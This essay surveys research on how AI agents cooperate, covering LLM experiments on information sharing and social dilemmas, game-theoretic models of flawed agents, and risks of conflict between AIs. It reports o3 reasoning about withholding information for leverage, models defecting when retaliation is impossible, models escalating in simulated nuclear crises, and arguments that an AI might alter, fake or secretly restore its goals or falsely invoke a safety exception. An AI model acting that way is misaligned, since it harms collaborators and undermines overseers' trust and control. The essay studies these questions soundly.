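Agents might score low because they would not share information, or because they were bad at requesting it and finishing tasks. Yadav and colleagues separated these explanations by automating one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system sent every useful request in every round, so the agents only had to answer requests and submit tasks. If output stayed low, the agents were probably failing to share. In the other version, the system answered every request truthfully, so low output had to come from poor requests or late submissions.

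The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the ceiling.

| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information well but was poor at asking for it. When the system made the requests on the model's behalf, its output almost tripled. Automating the requests did not help o3 at all, but o3 did almost perfectly when the system answered its requests, so it knew how to ask for information and submit a task. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini fell short mainly because they did not cooperate.

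That conclusion is convincing for o3 but doubtful for o3-mini. In the normal game, o3-mini answered 95% of the requests it received, compared with 60% for o3. But o3-mini's output fell from 50% to 17% when the system sent the requests automatically. An agent that was only unwilling to share should have done about as badly in both versions. The automated system contacted every listed holder of every missing piece in every round, so o3-mini may have struggled with the number of messages. If so, the automated version, which was meant to measure willingness to share, also measured how well a model handled a heavy workload.

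### What the models wrote

Each agent also recorded private thoughts before acting. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these thoughts for phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39% of o3's thoughts and 8% of GPT-5-mini's, but in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. The company had no market, yet o3 wrote about "leverage" and "bargaining position" and called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

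Yadav and colleagues interpret this as deliberate strategy. But one of o3's thoughts suggests a simpler mistake: "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." An agent keeps its copy of whatever it sends, so it loses no information by sending first. If o3 believed otherwise, it was held back partly by a misunderstanding of the rules. Waiting would also have done more damage because all ten agents were copies of the same model. If every agent waits for the others to send first, few of them get what they need.

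Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that written thoughts may not show what caused a decision, since a model can produce a rationale for a choice it would have made anyway. One reason for caution is that only 0.1% of o3-mini's thoughts contained language about withholding, although the automation test had classed it with o3 as a model that failed to cooperate. Either the thoughts left out the cause of its failure, or the test misclassified it.

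### Three small changes

Yadav and colleagues then tried three ways to raise output. The first was to add an explicit protocol to the instructions, telling agents to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit tasks as soon as possible. The second was to pay agents 1,000 dollars, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece they shared. The third was to hide the other agents' revenues. The table gives the number of tasks completed, out of a possible 204.

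| Model | Normal game | Explicit protocol | Sharing bonus | Hidden scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

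The 1,000-dollar bonus for sharing nearly tripled o3's output, which gives a rough check on whether spite was to blame. A task worth 10,000 dollars needs four pieces, so each piece is worth 2,500 dollars to the recipient on average. A spiteful agent would share for the bonus only if *s*, the weight it put on a rival's loss, was below 0.4, so strong spite would have made the bonus useless. Mild spite, indifference or a mistaken belief that information was worth hoarding could each explain the improvement. Even with the bonus, o3 reached only half the ceiling, so it had other problems too.

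GPT-5-mini responded differently. The automation test had identified it as a model that failed to share, but a protocol telling it to share helped more than paying it did. It may have understood the general instruction to cooperate as allowing trades, in which case it had a motive to help but lacked a clear description of what cooperation required. An unwilling agent would have had no more reason to obey the protocol than the original instruction.

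Hiding the scores had mixed effects. Several models improved, which fits the idea that seeing rivals' revenues made them compete. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse, perhaps because it had used the public information to coordinate. But the experiment also removed public system messages and the agents' memory of their own earlier thoughts at the same time, so it cannot show which of the three removals caused these effects.

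### Tests on newer models

The models in these three studies came out in 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the costless-help experiment on models released in 2026. But several teams have tested newer models in social dilemmas, and their results weaken the claim that reasoning itself is the cause.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four one-shot dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game. All the newer models defected nearly every time, whether or not they used extended reasoning. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even their ordinary models on text produced by reasoning models. If so, the tendency to defect could have spread from reasoning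 models to the rest, and comparing the two types would no longer reveal where it came from.

They also changed the games so that cooperating could earn a player more points than defecting. In one version, the same two players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time, so a game lasted five rounds on average. The Prisoner's Dilemma they used has the same payoffs as Bill and Rose's. Against a partner who cooperates until betrayed and then always defects, cooperating earns 2 points a round, or 10 in total on average. Defecting from the start earns 3 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 7 in total on average. A selfish agent that looks ahead should therefore cooperate with such a partner.

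In experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, many AI models cooperated more when the same players met repeatedly. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, average earnings across four dilemmas rose from 7 in one-shot games to 59 in repeated ones. With enforceable contracts, they reached 80. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored about the same in the repeated games with and without extended reasoning (63 and 65). The researchers also simulated a population in which the models that earned more became more common. Average earnings fell to 2 in the one-shot games but rose to 99 in the repeated games. These results are good evidence for a modest version of the optimistic view, that capable selfish agents often cooperate when the rules make cooperation worthwhile.

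Models differ far more when nobody gives them a goal. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, most of them over several rounds. The models performed similarly in games of coordination and competition, but in cooperation games their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% (OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5% (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6). A model's developer predicted how often it cooperated better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did.

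Cooperation also changed in opposite directions across OpenAI's and Google's models. It fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% in Gemini 3 Flash. If greater capability by itself reduced cooperation, Google's models should not have become more cooperative as they improved. Extended reasoning again made little difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39% of the time with it and 40% without it.

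The gap between the highest and lowest rates in Affonso's study partly reflects different opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 and the other most advanced models played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, once per opponent in each game, while the smaller models also played one another. The trends from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano and from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash do not have this problem, because all four models played in the same tournament.

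A high rate of cooperation can also hide a selfish strategy. In ten-round games, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the first nine rounds but never in the last, when nobody could retaliate. A calculating selfish agent might do the same. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, which suggests that it places some value on cooperation itself, although Affonso notes that it may not have applied the standard argument for defecting at the end.

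### Reasoning that leads to cooperation

More thought can also give an agent a new reason to cooperate. Evidential decision theory, for instance, favours cooperating with an agent that reasons the same way. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested this by telling models how similar they were to the other player in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, on a scale from 0 to 100%.

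Suppose Bill expects Rose to copy any change he makes with probability *b*. If both keep their caps, he gets 1. If he switches to giving, she also gives with probability *b*, so he averages 2*b*. Switching is better when *b* is above 50%.

Six of the nine models behaved roughly like this, always defecting when the stated similarity was 0 and always cooperating once it reached some point between 60% and 80%. In their written reasoning, they mostly justified cooperation as the best choice for themselves and seldom mentioned concern for the other player. Higher reasoning effort brought the models' behaviour closer to a formal version of the argument. Kundu and colleagues also cite tests by Anthropic in which more capable models favoured evidential decision theory more. If that trend continues, agents that reason alike may cooperate more as they improve.

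Some of the models also cooperated when the similarity score was random noise, and three cooperated at least sometimes when they knew only that a score existed. Such agents would be easy to exploit, because a rival could invent a high score and then defect. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, however, defected even when the stated similarity was 100%, often because it treated the other player's choice as independent of its own.

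Leaving out explicit reasoning does not guarantee dependable cooperation either. *The Memory Curse* (2026) found that in several dilemmas, models without explicit reasoning behaved very differently from one run to the next.

### An experiment that could settle the matter

Most of these studies changed several things at once. A reasoning model usually differs from an ordinary one in its training as well as in how long it thinks, and the experiments also differ in whether they give the model a goal and whether cooperation could serve that goal. A decisive experiment would vary these factors separately by testing the same model at several levels of reasoning effort, with different goals and in different games.

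| Goal in the instructions | Game | If reasoning serves the stated goal | If reasoning erodes cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise group revenue | Helping is free | More reasoning brings more sharing | More reasoning brings less sharing |
| Maximise own points | One-shot dilemma | Cooperation falls | Cooperation falls |
| Maximise own points | Repeated dilemma | Cooperation rises | Cooperation falls |
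| None | One-shot dilemma | The result depends on the goal the model adopts | Cooperation falls |

The first and third rows matter most because the two views make opposite predictions there. The one-shot dilemma with a selfish goal has produced some of the most striking results, but it cannot distinguish between the two views.

The experiment would also need more models, about 30 for a good chance of detecting a moderately strong correlation of 0.5 between capability and cooperation. Before play begins, the researchers should check that each agent understands the rules, including that it keeps a copy of what it sends. To test whether an agent's written reasoning affects its decisions, they could edit that reasoning partway through, for example by deleting a remark about bargaining chips, and see whether the agent then shares more.

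Even a clear result might not carry over to other settings. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) links models' behaviour in games to how well they work together on scientific tasks, which suggests that the games measure something useful. But sharing files in an imaginary company is very different from deciding whether to attack, which researchers have studied separately in simulated crises.

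## Can a few flawed agents spoil cooperation for the rest?

Even if most AI agents come to reason well and have good reasons to cooperate, some will probably still be flawed. Suppose 1% of agents can never reach a deal with anyone. If agents meet in random pairs, about 98% of meetings are between two agents without this flaw. As long as those meetings go well, flawed agents can waste only about 2% of the possible gains from cooperation.

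The loss can be much larger if the possibility of meeting a flawed agent changes how sound agents treat each other. Economists have found several ways this can happen, and at least one case in which a little irrationality makes everyone more cooperative.

### A single slip

The mildest flaw is an occasional mistake in carrying out a decision. For example, an agent means to cooperate, but a message gets lost and the other side sees a betrayal.

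Tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma usually use slightly different payoffs from Bill and Rose's. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did last. Two tit-for-tat agents earn 3 each in every round, as long as neither defects by mistake.

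Suppose A defects once by mistake. In the next round B copies the defection, while A copies B's earlier cooperation. Then A copies B's defection, and so on. They take turns defecting, averaging 2.5 a round, and only another mistake can end the alternation. If the agent due to defect cooperates by mistake, they return to full cooperation. If the agent due to cooperate defects by mistake, both defect every round until a further mistake restarts the alternation.

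The two kinds of mistake are equally likely, so half the exits from alternation lead to full cooperation and half to full defection. Every exit from either of those leads back to alternation. In the long run, the pair therefore spends half its time alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter defecting. The average payoff is

0.25 × 3 + 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.25

Two players who chose by flipping coins would earn exactly the same.

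The mistake rate does not appear in this calculation and affects only how soon cooperation first breaks down. If each move goes wrong 1% of the time, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average, so a short game will often have none. The long-run result is also the same if only A makes mistakes, so a reliable agent that plays tit-for-tat with an unreliable one loses as much as its partner does.

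Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, call this pattern a "death spiral". Their tournaments include a common remedy, generous tit-for-tat, which ignores one defection in ten at random. An agent can safely forgive more often than that, up to a limit. If it forgives a fraction *g* of defections, a partner that defects once and then goes back to cooperating first gains 2 points, by getting 5 instead of 3. In the next round the agent retaliates with probability 1 − *g*, in which case the partner loses 3 points. Deliberate defection is unprofitable as long as 3(1 − *g*) is at least 2, so *g* can be as high as one in three.

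At that rate, a mistake puts the agents out of step for 1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + … = 3 rounds on average, and each of those rounds lowers the pair's combined score by 1 point. The table shows the points earned by agents following different rules if 1% of moves go wrong. The last column leaves out mistakes.

| Rule | Average when both agents follow it | Average against an agent that always defects |
|---|---|---|
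| Never forgive | 1.03 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1 |
| Forgive one defection in ten | 2.91 | 0.90 |
| Forgive one defection in three | 2.97 | 0.67 |

A little forgiveness prevents almost all the losses that mistakes would otherwise cause. But it also lets a hostile agent benefit without cooperating, so the best rule depends on whether an agent is more likely to meet partners that make mistakes or malicious ones.

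### Pretending to be obstinate

Rational agents may also copy flawed ones. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) studies bargaining in which either side might be obstinate, meaning that it always demands the same share and never concedes.

Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1, and each has a 1% chance of being a flawed type that always demands 0.6. Neither knows the other's type. An agent that reveals it is rational will have to accept 0.4, because the other can keep acting like the flawed type. So if both are rational, each demands 0.6 and waits for the other to give way.

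Suppose both agents have a discount rate of 0.1, which means that a payoff loses about 10% of its value for each period of delay. If A gives way now, it gets 0.4, so it loses 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for each period it waits. But if B gives way first, A gets 0.6, which is 0.2 more. If B gives way at a rate of 0.2 per period, A's expected gain from waiting is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 per period, which equals the loss.

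In equilibrium B must give way at this rate. If it were any faster, A would simply wait, and if it were any slower, A would give up immediately. The same reasoning applies to A. With a discount rate *r* and a demand *a* on both sides, the general formula is

rate of giving way = *r*(1 − *a*) / (2*a* − 1)

The chance that B is still holding out after *t* periods is e<sup>−0.2*t*</sup> until it reaches 1%, which takes ln(100)/0.2, or about 23, periods. An agent still holding out at that point must be obstinate. The chance cannot fall further because there is a 1% chance that B is obstinate and will never give way. Most standoffs end much sooner, after 2.5 periods on average, because either agent can end them.

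Each sound agent does no better by waiting than by giving way at the start, so its expected payoff is 0.4. Together the two expect 0.8 from a prize worth 1, and they lose the other 0.2 to delay. Two obstinate agents meet in only one case in 10,000, so nearly all of this waste comes from sound agents pretending to be obstinate. The waste would be greater if the obstinate type demanded more. With a demand of 0.8, sound agents would expect 0.2 each and waste 0.6 of the prize.

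Making obstinate agents rarer does not raise the expected payoff in this example. If only one agent in a million were obstinate, the expected payoff would still be 0.4, and a standoff could last 69 periods instead of 23. But the example is a special case because A and B are equally patient and imitate the same demand.

If B's discount rate is 0.2 while A's is still 0.1, A now has to give way at a rate of 0.4 to keep B willing to wait, so every period in which A holds out is stronger evidence that A is obstinate. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Levin, 2006), a set of notes on the model, explains that both agents must become certain of the other's obstinacy at the same moment. B's reputation grows more slowly, so B can keep up only by sometimes giving way at the very start. With a 1% chance of obstinacy, B gives way at the start 90% of the time, and most of the waste disappears.

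| B's discount rate (A's is 0.1) | Share of the prize lost if 1% are obstinate | Share lost if one in a million is obstinate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.12 | 9% | 2% |
| 0.20 | 2% | 0.02% |

Abreu and Gul prove that the loss shrinks to zero as obstinate types become rarer, except in exactly balanced cases. It also shrinks to zero if obstinate agents might insist on any of a wide range of shares, because sound agents then choose almost compatible demands. In that case, sound agents divide the prize in inverse proportion to their discount rates, so an agent twice as patient as the other gets two-thirds.

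Exact balance between two people would be a coincidence, but two copies of one AI system could easily have the same patience and the same reputation for demanding 0.6. The special case may therefore matter more for AI agents than the theorem implies.

### Arming against a rare aggressor

The obstinate type gives sound agents something to imitate. An aggressor can also do damage by frightening them.

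*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two players who decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. Nearly all players would prefer that neither side arm, but they would rather arm than be the only one who doesn't. A few want to arm whatever the other does. Neither player can observe how inclined the other is to arm.

The table gives a simplified example. Each group of agents arms once the chance that its opponent will arm reaches a certain level.

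| Share of agents | Chance of an armed opponent at which they arm | Total share now arming |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 (they always arm) | 1% |
| 2% | 1% | 3% |
| 4% | 3% | 7% |
| 8% | 7% | 15% |
| 16% | 15% | 31% |
| 32% | 31% | 63% |
| 37% | 63% | 100% |

Only 1% of agents are aggressors, but that is enough to make the most nervous 2% arm. Slightly less nervous agents now face a 3% risk, so they arm too. The fear spreads until it reaches even the calmest agents, which would have tolerated a risk above 50%. All this happens in the agents' reasoning before anyone acquires a weapon. Everyone arms, although 99% would have preferred that nobody did.

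The fear spreads to every agent only if, at every level of risk below 100%, the share of agents that would arm at that risk is greater than the risk. If the group of 16% did not arm until the risk reached 40%, the chain could stop with 15% of agents armed. If the 99% who are not aggressors all tolerated a 30% risk, the aggressors would have no effect on them.

Baliga and Sjöström call their version of this requirement the multiplier condition. It holds only if players are sufficiently uncertain about the size of each other's payoffs. Variety among the agents therefore allows the fear to spread, whereas in the bargaining model the harm comes from close similarity. A population of near-identical AI agents would be less exposed to this kind of arms race, as long as the agents knew how similar they were.

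Talk can break the chain, even though lying carries no direct penalty and promises aren't binding. This is surprising for two reasons. Fearon proved that such talk does not reduce the risk of war in his bargaining model, where a weak agent always gains by claiming to be strong. And in an arms race, all players want their opponent to stay unarmed, so it seems that everyone would promise peace and the promises would carry no information.

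Baliga and Sjöström show that players may nevertheless choose different messages. They illustrate the idea with three types of player, each of which can call itself a hawk or a dove:

- A very tough player will arm in any case. It says it is a dove, because that gives it the best chance of an unarmed opponent.
- A normal player arms only if it is almost sure that the other will. It also says it is a dove, for the same reason.
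- A fairly tough player mostly wants to match whatever the other does. It says it is a hawk. This makes the opponent more likely to arm, but removes the player's uncertainty about what the opponent will do.

Fear of the aggressors spreads to everyone else through the fairly tough players, whose hawkish message separates them from the rest. When two players both say they are doves, a normal player knows that the other is either normal or one of the rare aggressors, and that risk is too small to make it arm. If aggressors are rare enough, talk can reduce the probability of an arms race from 100% to almost zero.

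The aggressors lie in this equilibrium, so talk does not protect anyone who meets one. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the 1935 naval accord, which limited the German fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's. Britain took a chance on trusting Hitler, who signed treaties he did not intend to respect. Baliga and Sjöström think the 1963 test ban treaty may have been sincere on both sides.

Talk is also useless if striking first brings a large advantage, because each side then wants to attack even an opponent it expects to be peaceful. Talk also cannot remove a fear of false alarms. If A worries that B's warning system might malfunction and launch an attack, B's assurance of good intentions does not address that worry.

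### Irrationality that helps

Rare irrationality can also make cooperation possible where fully rational agents would defect. Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma for exactly 20 rounds, and both know this. In the last round, neither can lose future cooperation by defecting, so both defect. Since they will defect in round 20 whatever happens earlier, neither has a reason to cooperate in round 19. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Two rational agents who know each other to be rational therefore earn 1 point each per round, or 20 in total, when they could have earned 60 each by always cooperating.

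Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that a small chance of meeting an agent that can only play tit-for-tat can make cooperation rational. In a rough calculation, if B is such an agent, A gets 3 × 20 = 60 points by cooperating in all 20 rounds, compared with 5 + 19 = 24 by always defecting. If B is instead a rational agent that always defects, A loses only 1 point by cooperating once and then defecting for the rest of the game.

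So A risks 1 point to gain 36. The test is worthwhile if the chance that B plays tit-for-tat is more than 1 in 37, or about 2.7%. In a game of 100 rounds, A could gain 196 points, so a chance of about 0.5% would be enough.

A rational B knows that A will keep cooperating as long as B looks like a tit-for-tat player, and will stop once B defects. B therefore imitates tit-for-tat until the end is near. Both agents cooperate for most of the game, even though very likely neither of them is the irrational type.

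In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the model on people in laboratory experiments and concluded that it appears to predict their behaviour well. Gemini 3 Pro's last-round defections in Affonso's games fit the same pattern, though they do not show why it defected.

*Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small doubt about how many rounds there will be can also stop cooperation from unravelling, even without irrational players. But the same doubt allows almost any other result in which each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself, so cooperation is possible but not certain.

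### Which way rare flaws cut

The lecture notes *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (1993) point out that the unusual players in the Kreps model have little direct influence and matter because other players imitate them. The same is true of obstinate bargainers. In both cases a rational agent gains from a reputation for being irrational, so the outcome depends on what that reputation helps the agent do.

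A reputation for playing tit-for-tat leads the other side to cooperate, which benefits both agents, and both can maintain that reputation at the same time. A reputation for obstinacy instead leads the other side to concede, so one agent gains at the other's expense, and if both insist on a share of 0.6, they end up in conflict.

The effect of possible irrationality also depends on how well sound agents would have done without it. In the 20-round game, they would have earned 1 point a round, so irrationality could raise scores much more than it could lower them. In the bargaining game, two agents known to be sound would have agreed almost at once, so doubt about their soundness could only make the outcome worse.

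In the arms race, sound agents alarm their neighbours without imitating the aggressor. Their defence looks just like an attack, because weapons bought for protection also threaten others. If the agents could protect themselves in ways that threatened nobody, such as by keeping backups of their data, the first nervous group could take precautions without alarming the next.

The damage also depends on whether sound agents can retaliate only against the agent that defected. Suppose 99 agents play tit-for-tat and one always defects, and every pair plays a long game without mistakes. The 99 sound agents stop cooperating with the defector but keep cooperating with each other. Each earns about 1 point a round against the defector and 3 against every other agent, an average of 2.98.

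A common fund gives no such protection. In the four-player public goods game described earlier, if one player keeps its 100 points, the other three still get 150 each, which is more than the 100 they would have without a fund. But they can punish the free-rider only by ceasing to contribute, which also hurts the other contributors. If they all stop, everyone ends up with 100. A single flawed agent can therefore end cooperation for the whole group, but only if the others retaliate.

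### Agents that make themselves obstinate

All these models take the number of flawed agents as given. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that a rational AI might turn itself into a flawed agent. In their example, two agents must agree on how to split 100 dollars, and neither gets anything if they fail. If one agent changes its own goals so that it would hate to receive less than 80 dollars, and the other can see this, the other will probably settle for 20.

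If a rational agent acts tough but keeps its old goals, its threat to walk away from 50 dollars is not credible, because it would rather have the money. Changing its goals makes the threat true. This works only if the agent cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe its goals. An agent powerful enough to ignore everyone else would have no reason to change.

Two agents that have both made this change get nothing when they meet, but that does not stop rational agents from making it. Miller and colleagues describe a population of "aggressive" and "passive" agents in which both kinds survive, because aggression benefits an agent only while enough others are passive.

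The 80-dollar example shows how much this could cost. Suppose each agent has to choose its goals before it knows whom it will meet, and two ordinary agents split the money equally. If a fraction *q* of agents are tough, then

- a tough agent gets 80 from an ordinary one and nothing from another tough one, an average of 80(1 − *q*)
- an ordinary agent gets 50 from another ordinary one and 20 from a tough one, an average of 50(1 − *q*) + 20*q*

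These are equal when *q* is 0.6. At that point 36% of negotiations are between two tough agents and fail, and everyone averages 32 dollars instead of 50. This happens even though every agent started out sound and made rational choices.

This makes it harder to say which agents are flawed. A tough agent has a goal its designers never intended and turns down deals they would have wanted, so it is mis-specified by the definition used here. Yet it adopted that goal because doing so best served its original one. Replacing it with a sound agent would not necessarily prevent the conflict, because the replacement might change its goal in the same way.

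Self-modification can also make agents easier to cooperate with. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent that cares only about making paperclips and another that cares only about making thumbtacks. Each changes its goals to value both products equally, so neither has any reason to betray the alliance. An agent could also give itself a strong dislike of breaking promises. Miller and colleagues expect agents to make whichever changes lead others to treat them better, but say we should be very uncertain about which changes would help in a negotiation.

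The argument is theoretical and depends on agents being able to verify each other's goals. An agent would do even better by only pretending to change its goals, or by hiding a program that later restored the original ones. Other agents would know this, so they would discount any change they saw. When goals are harder to verify, an agent has less to gain from toughness, but also less to gain from real trustworthiness.

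### Tournaments with language models

Payne and Alloui-Cros put language models into populations with many kinds of partner. Most of their seven tournaments began with 24 agents, two for each of twelve strategies. Ten of the strategies were simple programs, such as tit-for-tat and random choice, and the other two were models from OpenAI and Google. Every agent played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against every other. Strategies that scored above average then gained copies while the rest lost them, and this continued for five phases. The researchers gave the models the payoffs and the chance that a match would end after each round, and told them to maximise their total score.

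The most dramatic result came when a match had a 75% chance of ending after each round, so that it lasted 1.33 rounds on average. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 95.7% of its moves and had disappeared by the third phase. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2.2% of its moves and grew from 2 copies to 16.

Given its instructions, GPT-4o mini was making a mistake by cooperating. Even against a partner that would cooperate until betrayed, cooperating earns an average of 3 × 1.33 = 4 points, while defecting from the start earns 5 + 0.33 = 5.33. Cooperation made much more sense when matches had only a 10% chance of ending after each round, and in that setting GPT-4o mini went from 2 copies to 3.

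In the short matches, the flawed agent supplied most of the cooperation and better reasoners took advantage of it, so it did not spoil cooperation for the others. By the fourth phase, only Gemini and a suspicious version of tit-for-tat were left. Both usually open with a defection, so they would have earned about 1 point a round from each other, whereas a population of cooperators would have earned 3. The tournament also exaggerated the gap between the two models by squaring each strategy's score relative to the average before assigning copies. GPT-4o mini averaged 2.171 points a move, only slightly less than Gemini's 2.207.

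To test whether one persistently erratic agent would upset the others, Payne and Alloui-Cros ran another tournament in which they put an agent that chose at random back into the population in each phase. Each match had a 10% chance of ending after each round. Generous tit-for-tat doubled from 2 copies to 4, but didn't grow in the corresponding tournament where the random agent wasn't put back. They conclude that even a little persistent noise can disrupt a purely cooperative equilibrium, and that the strategies that do well punish defection but quickly return to cooperation.

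That fits the arithmetic of forgiveness, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because the two tournaments contained about the same amount of noise. Without the change, random agents were still present in every phase but the last, and each tournament had six copies in total across its phases. The models' cooperation rates also hardly differed. Gemini cooperated 84.4% of the time when the random agent returned and 85.2% when it didn't, and GPT-4o mini 87.3% and 87.6%.

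The final tournament is more informative about a mixed population. It started with four copies each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the random agent and a program that guesses its opponent's strategy, so a fifth of the population was erratic at first. The three models still cooperated between 92.5% and 95.8% of the time over the whole tournament, and the random agents were gone by the fourth phase. This many erratic agents did not prevent the others from cooperating, at least in a game where agents can respond to each partner separately.

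The models were small and are now well out of date, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once. The random agent was also an easy flawed agent to deal with, since it made no demands and gave the models nothing worth imitating. None of the tournaments included an obstinate bargainer or an aggressor that the others had reason to fear.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied accidents in a setting where fear matters much more. Three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The simulation occasionally replaced a leader's chosen action with a more aggressive one. The affected leader knew this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the action.

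An opponent in this position has the same problem as a tit-for-tat player whose partner has defected by accident, but misjudging the other side's intentions could do far more harm than losing a few points. A leader could say that an attack was an accident, but a real aggressor would have every reason to say the same. The models were not very forgiving in general. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew, and threats provoked escalation more often than compliance.

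## Will AI agents learn to avoid conflict before they can do serious damage?

AI agents may go through a period when they can start a destructive conflict but can't yet use the methods that sufficiently rational agents would use to avoid one. The United States and the Soviet Union were in a similar position when they built enormous nuclear arsenals without any reliable way to prove their intentions or bind their future leaders.

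The length of this period would matter a great deal. Suppose the risk of a disastrous conflict is 5% a year until agents acquire the missing abilities, and zero after that. If the gap lasts one year, the total risk is 5%. If it lasts four years, the risk is 1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or about 19%, and over ten years it is about 40%, even though the agents end up equally good at avoiding conflict in every case.

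### Why the ability to make peace may come late

Clifton gives three reasons why AGIs might fight even though they could in principle make commitments and disclose information better than people can. One is that early AGIs, or the weaker systems before them, might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can design successors, examine an opponent's inner workings or foresee where their own reasoning will lead them. Until then, they may be little better than people at proving their strength or keeping promises.

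There is some reason to expect that AI agents will be able to attack each other before they can prove that their successors will honour a treaty. An attacker needs to find only one weakness, whereas such a proof has to rule out every way the successor might break the treaty. This order is not certain, because an agent that writes software well enough to break into a rival's computers might also be able to write a trustworthy successor.

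Competition could also keep agents from using abilities they already have. Suppose A and B, from the prize example, know how to make themselves transparent and able to keep promises, but the redesign takes time. If both redesign themselves, they can settle at 60 to 40. Otherwise they fight, and if only one has taken the time to redesign itself, it falls behind and its chance of winning drops by 25 percentage points. A's payoff is listed first.

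| | B redesigns itself | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **A redesigns itself** | 60, 40 | 25, 55 |
| **A presses on** | 75, 5 | 50, 30 |

Each agent does better by pressing on regardless of what the other does, so this is another Prisoner's Dilemma. They fight, even though each would be 10 better off if both stopped.

The result depends on how much stopping lowers an agent's chance of winning. If the drop were less than 10 percentage points, neither agent would gain by pressing on while the other redesigned itself. Agents that expected each other to stop could then safely do so, though stopping would still be a mistake for an agent that expected its rival to press on. A quicker way to become transparent might therefore prevent a fight. Clifton thinks the pressure not to stop is most plausible early in a period of rapid progress, when several AI systems are gaining power at once.

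Clifton's remaining reason is that a very complex agent's willingness to fight is hard to verify. Clifton's example is whole civilisations of AGIs in the far future, so the problem matters less for the first dangerous agents.

### Commitments that outlast the agents that made them

Early agents could also leave their successors unable to make peace. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, gives an example in which two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. As in any commitment race, both may do so before either sees the other's commitment. Even wise successors would then be bound to make demands that add up to 120%.

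As a precaution, an agent could let its successor drop its demand if a rival makes an incompatible one. But a rival that knew this could make a high demand and wait for the successor to back down. An agent that foresees this may prefer a commitment that nobody can revoke.

People might also remove good options through rules they intend as safety measures. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt goals that made threats against it less harmful. The Center suggests a narrow exception for that situation. Developers would have to word it carefully, since an AI with bad goals would have a reason to claim that the exception applied.

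Training can also give an agent a way of bargaining that nobody chose. Torges points out in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that the random starting values of an agent's neural network, or the opponents it happened to meet in training, could determine whether it treats a threat as a bluff. Two agents might continue to differ in this way for a long time, because their interactions may provide too little evidence to show which is right.

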